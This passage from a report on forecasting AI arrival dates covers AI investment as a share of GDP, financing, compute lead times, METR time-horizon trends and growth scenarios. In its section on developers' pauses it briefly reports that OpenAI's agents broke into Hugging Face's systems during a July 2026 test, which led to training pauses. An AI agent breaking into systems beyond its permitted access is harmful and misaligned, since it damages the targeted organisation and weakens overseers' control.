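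Private investors have put far more than that into railways. British railway investment peaked at 7 per cent of GDP and half of all investment in the economy, according to FocusEconomics' *Railway Mania*. A rough check supports this. The Property Chronicle gives £44 million of railway investment in 1847, and Odlyzko puts British GDP in the period at £460 million to £600 million, which makes the share 7.3 to 9.6 per cent. Individual investors, Charles Darwin among them, provided almost all of the money. For the United States, Advisor Perspectives (2025) reports estimates by the technology analyst Paul Kedrosky of 6 per cent of GDP for railways and 1 per cent for telecoms at its peak. (The article dates the telecoms peak to 2020, evidently a slip for 2000.)

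The railways show that private investment in one technology can reach 6 to 10 per cent of output for a few years without government compulsion. They are weaker evidence that AI investment could stay at that level, because track lasts for decades, while Google expects its servers to last six years, so AI investors would have to keep paying for replacements. The comparison also slightly overstates AI's share, because railway investment went into lines at home, while some of the four companies' capex goes abroad. If half of it goes to American sites, that half is about 1.1 per cent of US output, which is close to the telecoms peak. The telecoms boom ended at that peak, but there is no reason why another boom should end at the same share.

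Wartime spending shows how much of GDP a country can physically devote to one purpose, more than how much it is likely to spend on AI. The St. Louis Fed's *Which War Saw the Highest Defense Spending?* (2020) puts US defence spending above 40 per cent of GDP in 1943 and 1944. The government taxed, borrowed and directed industry on a scale it has not tried since. Much of the money also paid for soldiers, whose numbers reached 12 million by 1945. AI spending cannot expand through recruitment in this way because it needs advanced chips, and a new chip factory takes longer to build than the United States spent fighting that war.

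A forecaster cannot infer from any of these peaks that the share will remain high. *The AI investment race* (2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution owned by central banks, models AI companies as rivals in a race where the winner takes most of the revenue. In the model, each company invests more than the technology's benefit to society justifies, which makes the boom prone to a disruptive end. According to EconoFact, American railway companies also overbuilt with borrowed money before a bust. Competition can thus push the share above a level that investors will sustain.

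### Finance

The four companies spent $515 billion on capex in the first nine months of 2026 and probably at least $100 billion in the last quarter of 2025. Their free cash flow over those twelve months was $62 billion, so their operations generated at least $680 billion in cash, or 2.1 per cent of US output. Capex above that level has to come from rising profits, borrowing or selling shares.

To spend 4 per cent of US output, about $1.3 trillion a year, the companies would need some $600 billion a year from outside at present earnings. Together with Oracle, they were issuing bonds at a rate of about $290 billion a year in 2026, so they would have to double that. This is a large increase, but not an implausible one for companies with high profits. At 7 per cent of output, they would need about $1.6 trillion a year from outside, and investors would have to expect very large revenues from AI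 to provide it.

*Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026) describes AI investment as surging both in dollars and as a share of GDP. The BIS summary of the paper (2026) predicts that companies will have to move from cash flow to debt, with private credit (loans from investment funds instead of banks) playing a rapidly growing part. It rates the risks to financial stability as moderate but says the boom's survival depends on AI companies meeting high earnings expectations. Share prices have risen far above what prices in debt markets imply, so lenders may stop funding the boom before shareholders do. Output could also matter sooner than in Cotra's rule, because a recession would reduce the companies' advertising and retail profits and make lenders more cautious at the same time.

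### Lead times and permission

Turning money into compute takes time. Epoch AI estimated the *lead time*, from planning a project to deploying the model, for different levels of investment by a single developer.

| Compute investment | What the developer needs | Lead time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Under $30 million | Rented chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Purchased chips | About 6 months |
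| $3 billion | A new data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | A very large data centre or power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | A major upgrade to a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | A new advanced chip factory | 4–5 years |

Epoch expects investors to increase compute in steps, perhaps tenfold at a time, and to check the returns before committing to the next step. Each tenfold increase adds about a year to lead times, which delays those checks and slows the growth of investment. OpenAI had more than $15 billion of compute in mid-2025, and its compute stock was growing 2.2-fold a year. On that trend a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2030, but with the extra delays Epoch expects it around 2035. The delays cut average growth over the decade from 2.2-fold to about 1.5-fold a year, roughly halving the logarithmic growth rate.

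Epoch thought the slowdown would probably come soon. It has not yet appeared in OpenAI's commitments, which roughly tripled between 2025 and 2026. Developers can also beat typical lead times, as xAI did when it built the first phase of Colossus in 122 days. But late deliveries have already led Microsoft to lower its 2026 capex guidance, so delays are reducing spending a little.

Electricity limits a single site more tightly than it limits national spending. In a separate study, Epoch AI judged that campuses drawing 1 to 5 gigawatts would probably be possible by 2030, and that a network of sites could draw 2 to 45 gigawatts. Berg and Ho estimated that a national project could need 7.4 gigawatts for one training run at the end of 2027, more than New York City's average consumption. They thought the project could get this electricity if the government used emergency powers to give it priority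 for equipment and to requisition electricity from nearby plants.

Residents who object to a data centre's noise, water use or electricity demand can slow it by contesting permits. They can also raise objections through federal environmental reviews, which Epoch AI says took about four and a half years on average between 2010 and 2018, though it expects the reviews to matter less in the current political climate. A project refused in one county usually moves to another, so scattered opposition is better represented as a longer lead time than as a lower ceiling on the share spent on AI. The ceiling would fall if many states refused at once.

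### The developers' pauses in 2026

In the summer of 2026 the leading developers held back some training that they could afford. During a test in July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In August OpenAI announced that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. It kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on hold until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. The Associated Press reported that in late September, after a further incident, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models until it was confident of additional safeguards.

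These decisions had little visible effect on investment. The upper end of the four companies' combined capex guidance for the year fell by less than 1 per cent between July and October, partly because of Microsoft's late deliveries. The pauses changed how developers used the chips they already had. A forecaster should therefore treat a pause as a delay to the largest training run and keep the capex forecast unchanged, unless the pause lasts long enough for investors to doubt that the new capacity will earn anything.

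### Choosing a ceiling and a speed

After fixing the definition of spending and the denominator, the forecaster picks a ceiling by asking who would pay. The four companies' capex is now about 2.2 per cent of US output. A low ceiling is 2.5 per cent, slightly more than their own operations can fund. A middle ceiling of 4 per cent requires the companies to double their borrowing. A high ceiling of 7 per cent matches the lower estimate for the British railways. Anything above 10 per cent belongs in a separate scenario, because it needs either a government that mobilises the economy or returns from AI that investors can already see.

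The high case assumes that the share keeps growing at its latest rate of 69 per cent a year. The low and middle cases assume 30 per cent a year, which is half the latest rate in logarithmic terms, as Epoch's lead times suggest.

The largest run needs its own ceiling, because a developer can put more of its existing compute into one run without building anything. The starting point is the $3.7 billion, or 0.011 per cent of US output, that OpenAI would spend on final runs in 2026 if they took 7 per cent of its compute budget, as in 2024. This is an upper estimate for one run at that share. The low case keeps the share at 7 per cent, and the middle case gives half of the budget to a single run. In the high case, developers also merge their computing resources, which Berg and Ho think would multiply the compute of the largest project by 4 to 5. All three cases assume that compute budgets grow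 in line with capex, and that spending on the largest run grows about threefold a year until it reaches the ceiling.

| | Low | Middle | High |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ceiling on the four companies' capex, share of US output | 2.5% | 4% | 7% |
| Year capex reaches it | 2027 | 2029 | 2029 |
| Capex in 2029, with output growing 5% a year in current dollars | $0.9 trillion | $1.5 trillion | $2.6 trillion |
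| Ceiling on the largest run, share of US output | 0.013% | 0.14% | 1.1% |
| Year the largest run reaches it | 2027 | 2029 | 2031 |

Cotra's 1 per cent cap is thus close to the high case. Reaching it would take an investment boom as large as the railway boom, and the main developers would have to pool their compute and use half of it on one model. The ceilings on the largest run differ by a factor of more than 80, but the ceilings on capex differ by a factor of less than three, so most of the uncertainty about the largest run comes from how developers divide up their compute. That division can't be determined from GDP or capex data.

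Each case also needs a version in which the share falls after its peak, since spending on the Manhattan Project and Apollo dropped quickly and the railway booms ended in busts. A simple test is to halve the capex share for five years from 2029. In the middle case, this lowers the share to 2 per cent of output, slightly below its 2026 level.

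## Turning spending into an arrival date

To turn a spending forecast into an arrival date, a forecaster needs to know how capability responds to compute. The evidence comes from years when AI spending grew much faster than output, so the forecaster also has to ask what happens when the share of output spent on AI stops rising.

### Where the growth in compute comes from

Growth rates add for compute as they do for AI spending:

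growth of compute = growth of spending + growth of price-performance

Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. The cost of training grew about threefold a year between 2009 and mid-2022. Dividing compute growth by cost growth implies that price-performance improved 1.3- to 1.7-fold a year. The periods differ, so the split is rough, but rising spending accounts for about three-quarters of the growth in training compute on a logarithmic scale.

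Some of that spending paid for longer training runs. Yafah Edelman of Epoch AI estimated in a 2025 podcast that training compute would grow only 2.5- to 3-fold a year, instead of fivefold, if runs stopped getting longer. Edelman expected runs to stop lengthening once they reached three to six months. A developer that starts a shorter run later can use better chips and algorithms, and its product teams need the finished model soon.

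Developers can also give training a larger fraction of the compute they own. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that this could keep training compute growing fivefold a year for another one or two years after investment slows. But it would leave less compute for the experiments developers need to find better algorithms.

Spending on data centres has grown more slowly than spending on training. Wachter and Wachter (2026) report that the capex of the five largest spenders was $155 billion in 2022 and is forecast to reach $755 billion in 2026, an average rise of 49 per cent a year. If price-performance improves 1.4-fold a year, the amount of computing this spending can buy grows 2.1-fold a year. The world's stock of AI chips has grown faster, at about 3.3-fold a year, probably because the companies moved capex from other uses to AI servers, which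 they also cannot do indefinitely.

Estimates of algorithmic progress vary much more. Ho and colleagues (2024) found that the compute needed to reach a given capability in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, falls by two-thirds each year, a threefold gain in efficiency. Ho (2026) estimated a tenfold gain each year for the whole training process. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found yearly gains of only 1.5-fold for small models and 2.5-fold for the largest. Over five years, the difference between threefold and tenfold progress compounds to a factor of about 400. The estimates are so uncertain because researchers rarely observe algorithmic progress directly and usually infer it from the improvement in AI that compute doesn't explain. Any error in measuring capability or compute therefore ends up in the estimate.

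### METR's time horizon

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures capability by the length of the tasks that AI can complete. It times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, has AI agents attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve of the agents' success rate against the human time. The *time horizon* at 50 per cent reliability is the task length at which an agent is predicted to succeed half the time. Task length here means the time a person takes, and an agent may finish much sooner.

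GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a 50 per cent horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025) notes that GPT-5's horizon at 80 per cent reliability was only 26 minutes, although both horizons have doubled at about the same pace. From 2019 to 2025 they doubled every seven months. The 50 per cent horizon is about 2.4 doublings longer, so AI reaches any given task length at 80 per cent reliability about 17 months after reaching it at 50 per cent.

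A forecaster can use a horizon as a threshold, but has to say what length and reliability would count as transformative. An agent that completes month-long software projects half the time could greatly change AI research and still be unable to do many other jobs.

### From compute growth to horizon growth

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, derived a simple rule that connects the horizon to compute. Write *H* for the time horizon, *C* for training compute, *E* for the compute used in experiments and *A* for the efficiency of algorithms. They first assume that the horizon depends only on effective compute, *A* × *C*. It follows that:

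growth of *H* = γ × (growth of *A* + growth of *C*)

Here γ is the elasticity of the horizon with respect to effective compute. Nothing so far requires it to stay the same as AI improves.

They then assume that algorithms improve according to Jones's equation, with experimental compute as the only research input:

Ȧ/A ∝ E^λ / A^β

λ measures the return to research input, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. When *E* grows steadily, the growth rate of *A* settles at λ/β times the growth rate of *E*. Whitfill and colleagues put the half-life of this adjustment at months when compute grows as fast as it has recently, so they ignore it.

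If training and experiments each take a constant share of a developer's total research and development (R&D) compute, *K*, then *C* and *E* both grow at the same rate as *K*. Substituting gives:

growth of *H* = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of *K*

The last step uses the historical record, in which the horizon grew at a constant rate from 2019 to 2025 and R&D compute seems to have done the same. If λ and β are fixed, γ must also have been constant. The horizon's growth rate is then proportional to that of compute, so halving compute growth would halve the horizon's growth rate.

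Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at 0.454 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. The multiplier is therefore 0.454 × 1.95, or about 0.89. If compute grows fourfold a year, algorithms improve 3.7-fold and effective compute grows 15-fold. The horizon then grows 3.4-fold a year, doubling about every seven months, as METR found.

Leaving out human researchers does not change the result much. When Whitfill and colleagues include them, with OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year, halving the growth of compute cuts the growth of the horizon by about 45 per cent instead of 50. Other estimates put staff growth at the leading developers at two- to threefold a year. At those rates, and with compute growing fourfold a year before the slowdown, the same formula gives a cut of 36 to 40 per cent. A slowdown in investment would probably slow hiring as well, which would bring the cut back towards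 50 per cent.

### Testing the rule on Llama and Qwen models

The rule predicts that γ is constant, and Whitfill and colleagues tested this on two families of models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models within each family use nearly the same algorithms but different amounts of compute. If γ is constant, a plot of log horizon against log compute should be a straight line, with the same slope for both families. They measured the horizon for Llama on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does, and inferred the other horizons from benchmark scores.

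A single slope fitted the 30 data points well. It explained about 91 per cent of the variation (R² = 0.906) that remained after allowing each combination of model family and benchmark its own starting level. The trend flattened for the largest models, perhaps because Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same amount of text, which made some sizes less compute-efficient than others. Adjusting for this raised the R² to 0.949.

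The fit covers about four orders of magnitude of compute, which is useful evidence that the horizon follows a power law in training compute. But the experiment held algorithms fixed, so it tests only half of the rule. With λ/β at 0.95, better algorithms account for nearly half the growth in effective compute, and we can't tell from the experiment whether algorithmic progress would slow if experimental compute grew more slowly. We can't tell from the historical record either, because compute, staff and capability all rose together between 2019 and 2025.

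The remaining flattening could also mean that γ falls as models grow. A curve that allows for this fits slightly better, with an R² of 0.972. On that curve, the slowdown in compute would delay one-week tasks at 50 per cent reliability by seven years instead of two.

### The forecast under OpenAI's 2025 spending plan

To turn the rule into dates, Whitfill and colleagues needed a path for future compute. They took OpenAI's projections to 2030 from a September 2025 report in The Information, "OpenAI's $350 billion computing cost problem", and assumed that price-performance would keep improving at its 2018–2025 rate. In the resulting path, compute grows at about its historical rate until 2028 and then slows.

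AI would complete one-month tasks at 50 per cent reliability in 2029 on the old trend, and in 2033 under OpenAI's plan. At 80 per cent reliability, the delay is seven years. More demanding milestones are delayed longer because AI is further from reaching them when the slowdown begins.

A little arithmetic shows how severe the assumed slowdown is. If the horizon's growth rate falls to a fraction *k* of its old value, a milestone that was *n* years away is now *n*/*k* years away, so the delay is:

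delay = *n* × (1/*k* − 1)

The 80 per cent milestone is 17 months further off than the 50 per cent one, and its delay is three years longer. These gaps imply a *k* of roughly a third and a slowdown that begins around the start of 2028. Compute would then grow about 1.5-fold a year, little more than improvements in price-performance alone would provide, so the forecast in effect shows what happens when a developer's spending stops growing quickly.

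The historical compute series is approximate because Whitfill and colleagues built it from OpenAI's tax filings and Epoch AI's estimates, and had to guess which chips OpenAI used, how fully it used them and what it paid. They also published a web tool that converts any path of compute or spending into a path for the horizon, so a forecaster can replace OpenAI's plan with another one.

### What has changed since the forecast

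OpenAI's spending has not slowed. Its compute commitment for 2026 is about $50 billion, roughly three times its 2025 budget and a seventh of the $350 billion in The Information's headline. This is little evidence about the forecast slowdown, which was due to start two years later. A larger plan would shorten the delay to AI only if it kept compute growing quickly for longer, because the rule depends on the growth rate, not the total.

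Time horizons have grown faster than the rule predicts. If spending triples in a year and price-performance improves 1.4-fold, compute grows 4.2-fold, and the horizon should double every six or seven months. In "Time Horizon 1.1" (January 2026), METR put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. In March METR corrected its method, which lowered recent values by up to 20 per cent. The UK AI Security Institute (May 2026) estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months for the 80 per cent horizon. The rule would predict a doubling every four months only if compute grew about tenfold a year.

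Faster algorithmic progress could explain most of the gap. With Ho's tenfold yearly improvement and 4.2 times the compute, the horizon would double about every five months. But this explanation is partly circular, because researchers estimate algorithmic progress from the capability gains that compute doesn't account for. AI systems may also have begun to speed up the research that improves them.

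The measurements have become less reliable. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* says models are improving faster than researchers can measure. METR estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, but warned in May 2026 that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. METR has too few long tasks to tell a 20-hour horizon from a 40-hour one with any confidence.

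Even so, a 16-hour horizon is enough to change the forecast. A working month is about 167 hours, which is 3.4 doublings from 16. Counting from March 2026, when METR evaluated the model, AI would complete one-month tasks half the time by spring 2027 if the horizon doubles every four months, and by early 2028 if it doubles every seven. A slowdown that starts in 2028 would come too late to change either date much, so 2033 now looks too late for this milestone. It could still delay year-long tasks or tasks that need higher reliability.

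### Running out of GDP

The economist Basil Halperin bases an argument for later arrival dates on the limit on spending. His paper, "Running out of GDP: Straight lines to long timelines", does not appear to have come out yet. Cunningham and colleagues, including Halperin, cited it as forthcoming in September 2026. They summarised its point as being that productivity may not grow fast enough to support continued investment in AI R&D.

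The argument starts from a common way of forecasting AI, which is to plot capability on a logarithmic scale and extend the straight line. Developers stayed on that line by raising their spending much faster than output grew, which was possible only because AI's share of output kept rising. Once the share reaches its ceiling, spending can grow no faster than output. Compute then grows more slowly and the line bends, so milestones beyond the bend arrive much later than the straight line suggests.

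Some current trends are too steep to last long. According to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic's revenue has been growing at an annualised 8,400 per cent, and at that pace it would exceed world output in 2028. The trend will therefore end within a couple of years, but we can't infer from this how large AI revenue will be by then.

Spending may also stop rising well before it reaches any limit on the share of output that goes to AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the cost of the largest current training runs at about $500 million and projects $1 billion to $10 billion for the next generation. It warns that companies may cut investment sharply if revenue does not follow, which would slow the fivefold yearly growth in training compute and leave progress more dependent on algorithms. Disappointed investors would then slow the growth of compute just as a shortage of output would.

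Halperin's argument is strongest for thresholds far beyond present AI. If AI crosses the threshold while the share of output spent on AI is still rising, the ceiling on that share doesn't affect the date. The argument also assumes that AI does not make output grow much faster.

### A worked example

Suppose AI spending grows by 77 per cent a year, as the capex of Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta did in 2026, until its share of output reaches the ceiling. After that, spending grows with output, at 5 per cent a year. Price-performance improves 1.4-fold a year throughout. The table applies Whitfill and colleagues' rule to both periods.

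| Yearly growth | While the share rises | After it stops |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI spending | 1.77-fold | 1.05-fold |
| Price-performance | 1.4-fold | 1.4-fold |
| Compute | 2.5-fold | 1.5-fold |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 2.4-fold | 1.4-fold |
| Effective compute | 5.9-fold | 2.1-fold |
| Time horizon | 2.2-fold | 1.4-fold |
| Time for the horizon to double | 10 months | 24 months |

In logarithmic terms, spending growth falls by 91 per cent but compute growth by only 58 per cent, because chips keep getting cheaper. Going from one-month tasks to one-year tasks takes 3.1 years at the pace before the slowdown and 7.3 years at the pace after it. The starting pace is slower than METR's because the four companies' capex has grown more slowly than the leading developers' R&D compute. A developer whose compute had been growing fourfold a year would slow down more sharply, with its horizon going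 from doubling every seven months to doubling every 24.

US output has recently grown at close to 5 per cent a year in current dollars, but 5 per cent after inflation would be high. Moll and Imas (2026), who are very optimistic about AI's capabilities, consider 4 to 5 per cent a reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* Mittal, Ceppas de Castro and colleagues (2026) asked economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the public, and the median respondent in each group expected US growth of 2.5 per cent a year. Using 2.5 per cent instead of 5 would add about half a year to the 7.3 years.

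Price-performance matters more at this stage, and it may not keep improving at the same rate. Davidson estimates that price-performance doubles five times for each doubling of cumulative spending on chip research. If growth in that spending also slows to 5 per cent a year, the estimate implies that price-performance will eventually improve 1.28-fold a year instead of 1.4-fold. The horizon then takes 32 months to double, and going from one-month to one-year tasks takes 9.6 years. A forecaster who keeps the 1.4-fold rate through the slowdown is therefore assuming that chip research doesn't depend on the AI boom.

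Developers could soften the slowdown by moving compute from experiments to training. If a developer raises training's share of its R&D compute from 10 to 20 per cent, it doubles training compute and cuts experimental compute by a ninth. Under the rule, its horizon is then about 30 per cent longer. At 24 months per doubling, that equals about nine months of progress, but developers can double training's share only a few times.

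### From growth rates to a date

Under Davidson's threshold, AI that can perform all cognitive tasks arrives when a training run is equivalent to 10^36 operations with 2020 algorithms. In the 2025 podcast, Epoch AI's researchers expected the largest training run to use 10^29 operations by 2030, about a thousand times as many as runs at the time. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year from 2020, they will be about 59,000 times as efficient by 2030. That run would then be equivalent to about 6 × 10^33 operations with 2020 algorithms, and the threshold is about 170 times higher.

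How long the rest takes depends on what happens after 2030. In the first case below, training compute keeps growing fourfold a year. In the others, spending growth slows to 5 per cent a year.

| After 2030 | Yearly growth of effective compute | Threshold reached |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spending and algorithms keep their pace | 12-fold | 2032 |
| Spending slows, algorithms still improve threefold a year | 4.4-fold | 2033 |
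| Spending slows, and algorithms slow with compute | 2.1-fold | 2037 |

The date also depends on when the share stops rising. In the last case, moving the slowdown one year earlier delays AI's arrival by about 2.3 years, so a slowdown in 2028 would move the date from 2037 to 2041. The threshold is very uncertain, so the table is more useful for comparing cases than for choosing a year. Most of the delay in the last case comes from assuming that algorithmic progress slows along with compute growth.

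### If algorithms improve without more compute

That assumption is also the most disputed part of the rule. If AI systems can do AI research, a developer could use the chips it already has to run many of them as researchers and find better algorithms. Those algorithms would make the AI researchers more capable, and they would then find further improvements. Such a *software-only singularity* would let capability accelerate even with a fixed stock of compute, so progress would no longer track spending.

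Whitfill and colleagues exclude this by making experimental compute the only input to algorithmic progress. In their equation, a million more AI researchers add nothing without more compute for experiments. They acknowledge that this assumption is contestable and that their forecasts hold only until a software-only singularity begins. Their robustness check adds human researchers to the equation, but this does not answer the objection, because the number of human researchers does not rise automatically when AI gets better.

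In the model in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), research does speed up as AI becomes more capable. The model covers the period from AI that automates coding to AI that outperforms top experts in every field. By the end, the same compute produces research ten times as fast. The elasticity of research with respect to compute is 0.5, compute doubles every six months, and the period lasts 18 months. Solving the model's equation with compute frozen at its starting level gives about 32 months. Under the rule of Whitfill and colleagues, freezing compute would eventually stop progress.

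But the tenfold speed-up is an assumption, and evidence for anything like it is limited. A rough calibration by Cunningham and colleagues suggests that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it is getting stronger. AI systems that do research also need compute. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. If the budget is fixed, that compute has to come from experiments or training.

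Gundlach and colleagues' findings are another reason to expect compute to matter. If algorithms have improved faster for large models than for small ones, many of the improvements may be useful only with enough training compute. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which capability stops improving once algorithms get ahead of the available compute. AI researchers could then make a burst of progress on existing chips and have to wait for more chips.

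The software objection and Halperin's argument therefore both depend on whether AI takes over most AI research before the share of output spent on AI stops rising. If it does, the limit on spending may have little effect on the arrival date. If the share stops rising first, AI has to improve enough to take over that research with compute growing only about 1.5-fold a year.

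## Comparing faster economic growth with a larger share

A forecaster who has projected AI spending can change output or the share and see how far the arrival date moves. While the share is still rising, spending grows so fast that a somewhat stronger economy brings a spending threshold forward by only weeks. After the share stops rising, the same improvement can bring it forward by a year. Both results assume that a stronger economy leaves the path of the share unchanged, but wars, recessions and changes in investors' expectations usually affect both output and the share.

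### The time-shift rule

Suppose AI spending starts at *I*₀ and grows at a steady logarithmic rate *g*, so that after *t* years it is *I*₀e^(*gt*). It reaches a threshold *I*\* after:

*t* = ln(*I*\*/*I*₀) / *g*

If output or the share is *f* times as large, spending starts from *fI*₀ instead, and the time becomes:

*t* = ln(*I*\*/*I*₀) / *g* − ln(*f*) / *g*

Spending on AI therefore reaches the threshold ln(*f*)/*g* years sooner. The gain does not depend on the size of the threshold, so it is the same for $1 trillion a year as for $10 trillion.

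The capex of Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta is growing by 77 per cent a year, so *g* is ln 1.77, or 0.571. Raising GDP growth from 5 to 6 per cent for five years leaves output 4.85 per cent higher than it would have been, which gains ln 1.0485/0.571 = 0.083 years, or one month. Doubling the share gains ln 2/0.571 = 1.21 years, or about 15 months.

| Change | Multiplies spending by | Gain if spending grows 77% a year | Gain if spending triples each year |
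| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Output 1% higher | 1.01 | 6 days | 3 days |
| One extra point of GDP growth for five years | 1.05 | 1 month | 16 days |
| Share a tenth higher | 1.10 | 2 months | 1 month |
| Share doubled | 2 | 15 months | 8 months |

The last column matches the recent growth of OpenAI's compute budget. Every gain is smaller there because spending would soon have grown by the same amount anyway.

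Doubling output would also gain 15 months. But with one extra percentage point of growth a year, output would take about 73 years to reach double what it would otherwise have been. By contrast, the four companies' capex rose by 69 per cent relative to US output in a single year.

The rule assumes that the change is complete before spending reaches the threshold and lasts until then. If the threshold is only two years away, an extra percentage point of growth has two years to compound, and spending reaches the threshold 12 days sooner. If the share doubles for one year and then returns to its old path, spending reaches later thresholds no sooner, although the extra chips stay in use for some years.

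For a compute threshold, the forecaster divides by the growth rate of compute instead. If price-performance improves 1.4-fold a year, that rate is 0.571 + 0.336 = 0.907, and doubling the share brings the arrival date forward by nine months. Including algorithmic progress doesn't change this figure under Whitfill and colleagues' rule, because their rule ties algorithmic progress to compute. If algorithms improve independently of compute, the gain is smaller.

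### When the share has reached its ceiling

Once the share of output spent on AI reaches its ceiling, AI spending is a fixed fraction of output. It therefore reaches the threshold when output equals the threshold divided by the ceiling, whatever the share is today.

If the four companies' capex can rise to at most 4 per cent of US output, the middle ceiling, output must reach $50 trillion before capex can meet a threshold of $2 trillion a year. Growing by 5 per cent a year in current dollars from $32.3 trillion in 2026, output would get there in 2035. Doubling today's share would bring capex to its ceiling sooner, but capex would still not reach $2 trillion until 2035. Growth of 6 per cent would bring that date forward by a year and a half, while a ceiling of 5 per cent would move it to 2030.

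If the threshold is fixed in constant dollars, real growth is the right rate to use. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) forecasts real US growth of 2.3 per cent in both 2026 and 2027, according to The Straits Times' *IMF says AI investment propping up global growth* (2026). At that rate, output would take 19 years to grow by the same factor, and an extra percentage point of growth would shorten that by almost six years.

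Output growth therefore determines how fast spending grows from this point on. But compute grows at a logarithmic rate of 0.385, of which output growth contributes only 0.049, or 13 per cent, and cheaper chips contribute the other 0.336.

| Change | Gain for a spending threshold | Gain for a compute threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Output 1% higher | 2.4 months | 9 days |
| One extra point of GDP growth for five years | 12 months | 1.5 months |
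| Ceiling a tenth higher | 23 months | 3 months |
| Ceiling doubled | 14 years | 22 months |

(The last two rows assume that the share has time to reach the higher ceiling before spending or compute crosses the threshold.)

In these figures, progress in chips does not depend on the economy. If spending on chip research is also a fixed share of output, Davidson's estimate of the returns to that research implies that an extra percentage point of output growth eventually adds about five points to the growth of price-performance and one point to the growth of spending. The table below shows how long compute takes to grow tenfold at the ceiling under three assumptions.

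| Price-performance | Output grows 5% a year | Output grows 6% a year | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Improves 1.4-fold a year regardless of output | 6.0 years | 5.8 years | 2 months |
| Depends on chip research, which grows with output | 7.9 years | 6.6 years | 15 months |
| Does not improve | 47 years | 40 years | 8 years |

The second row describes the long run. Cumulative spending on chip research responds slowly to a change in yearly spending, so the gain over the first few years is closer to two months than to 15. For a forecaster who expects the share to stop rising soon and the threshold to be decades away, a view on who pays for chip research therefore matters more than a precise GDP forecast.

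### Rich countries and fast-growing countries

High output and fast output growth help in different ways. Some projects have a fixed cost, which a richer country can pay with a smaller share of its output. This is a *level effect*. When output grows, a country that spends a constant share can spend more each year, which is a *growth effect*.

The table gives the share of one year's output that each of two projects would take in the United States, China and a small rich country, the United Arab Emirates (UAE). One project is the size of Colossus's second phase ($10 billion), and the other is large enough to need a new advanced chip factory ($300 billion). China's growth figure comes from Business Standard's *Global economy nears limits of resilience as energy squeeze persists* (2026).

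| | Output | IMF growth forecast | $10 billion project | $300 billion project |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | $32.3 trillion | 2.3% (2027) | 0.03% | 0.9% |
| China | $20 trillion | 4% (2027) | 0.05% | 1.5% |
| UAE | $0.55 trillion | −3.9% (2026) | 1.8% | 55% |

(The outputs of China and the UAE are round figures at market exchange rates, which suit chips bought on world markets. China's output is larger relative to America's if measured by what it buys at home, such as engineers' time.)

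The UAE could pay for a cluster like Colossus but not for the larger project, and growth won't change that soon. Its output would have to grow almost 14-fold for $300 billion to be 4 per cent of it, which would take more than 50 years at 5 per cent a year. A small country can get around this limit by spending savings from earlier years or sharing the cost with foreign investors. The war with Iran has put the UAE into recession, but a 3.9 per cent fall in output hardly changes what it can afford.

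The United States and China can already afford both projects, so further growth would affect how much each country spends on AI in total, not whether either project goes ahead. If both countries kept spending the same share of output on AI, China's growth advantage of 1.7 percentage points would raise its AI spending relative to America's by about 18 per cent in ten years. China could get about the same increase by raising its share from 2 to 2.4 per cent. At these growth rates, and with constant exchange rates, China's output would take about 29 years to catch up with America's.

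Growth outside the United States and China matters less, because those two countries took more than 75 per cent of net AI-related imports in 2025, according to Business Standard's report on the IMF's latest outlook. India's economy is growing by 7 per cent a year, but this adds to AI spending mainly through Indian customers and investors. A forecast of world growth is therefore a poor substitute for growth forecasts for the countries whose companies buy the chips.

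Comparing countries can also make growth look like the cause of AI spending when it is the result. Mint's *IMF raises India's growth forecast for FY27 and FY28* (2026) gives forecasts of 10.7 per cent growth in Taiwan and 3.3 per cent in South Korea, and describes suppliers to the AI industry as doing better than other economies. Almost two-thirds of the extra trade in computing hardware comes from these two countries. Their economies are growing because others spend on AI, so their growth is weak evidence of how an independent rise in output would affect AI spending.

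### Would slower growth give more time for safe AI?

In *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?*, Yudkowsky (2013) asked whether a world growing by 1 per cent a year is more likely to get safe AI than one growing by 4 per cent. "FAI" stands for Friendly AI, his term for AI whose goals stay good for people as it improves itself. He pictured a race between the few people working on Friendly AI and a much larger field that might build unsafe AI first.

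His argument rested on how easily each kind of research can be divided up. He expected safety research to need a long chain of insights, so adding researchers would speed it up only a little. Work on unsafe AI could combine many pieces from separate teams, and it would probably also benefit more from computing power. A richer world puts more people and computers into both, but work on unsafe AI gains more from them. Slower growth would also delay unsafe AI, and he preferred a world where it arrives in 2055 to one where it arrives in 2035. He wanted to know whether a conscientious person should take or avoid opportunities to help the economy grow. He did not propose deliberately holding it back, which he thought risky and unlikely to have much effect.

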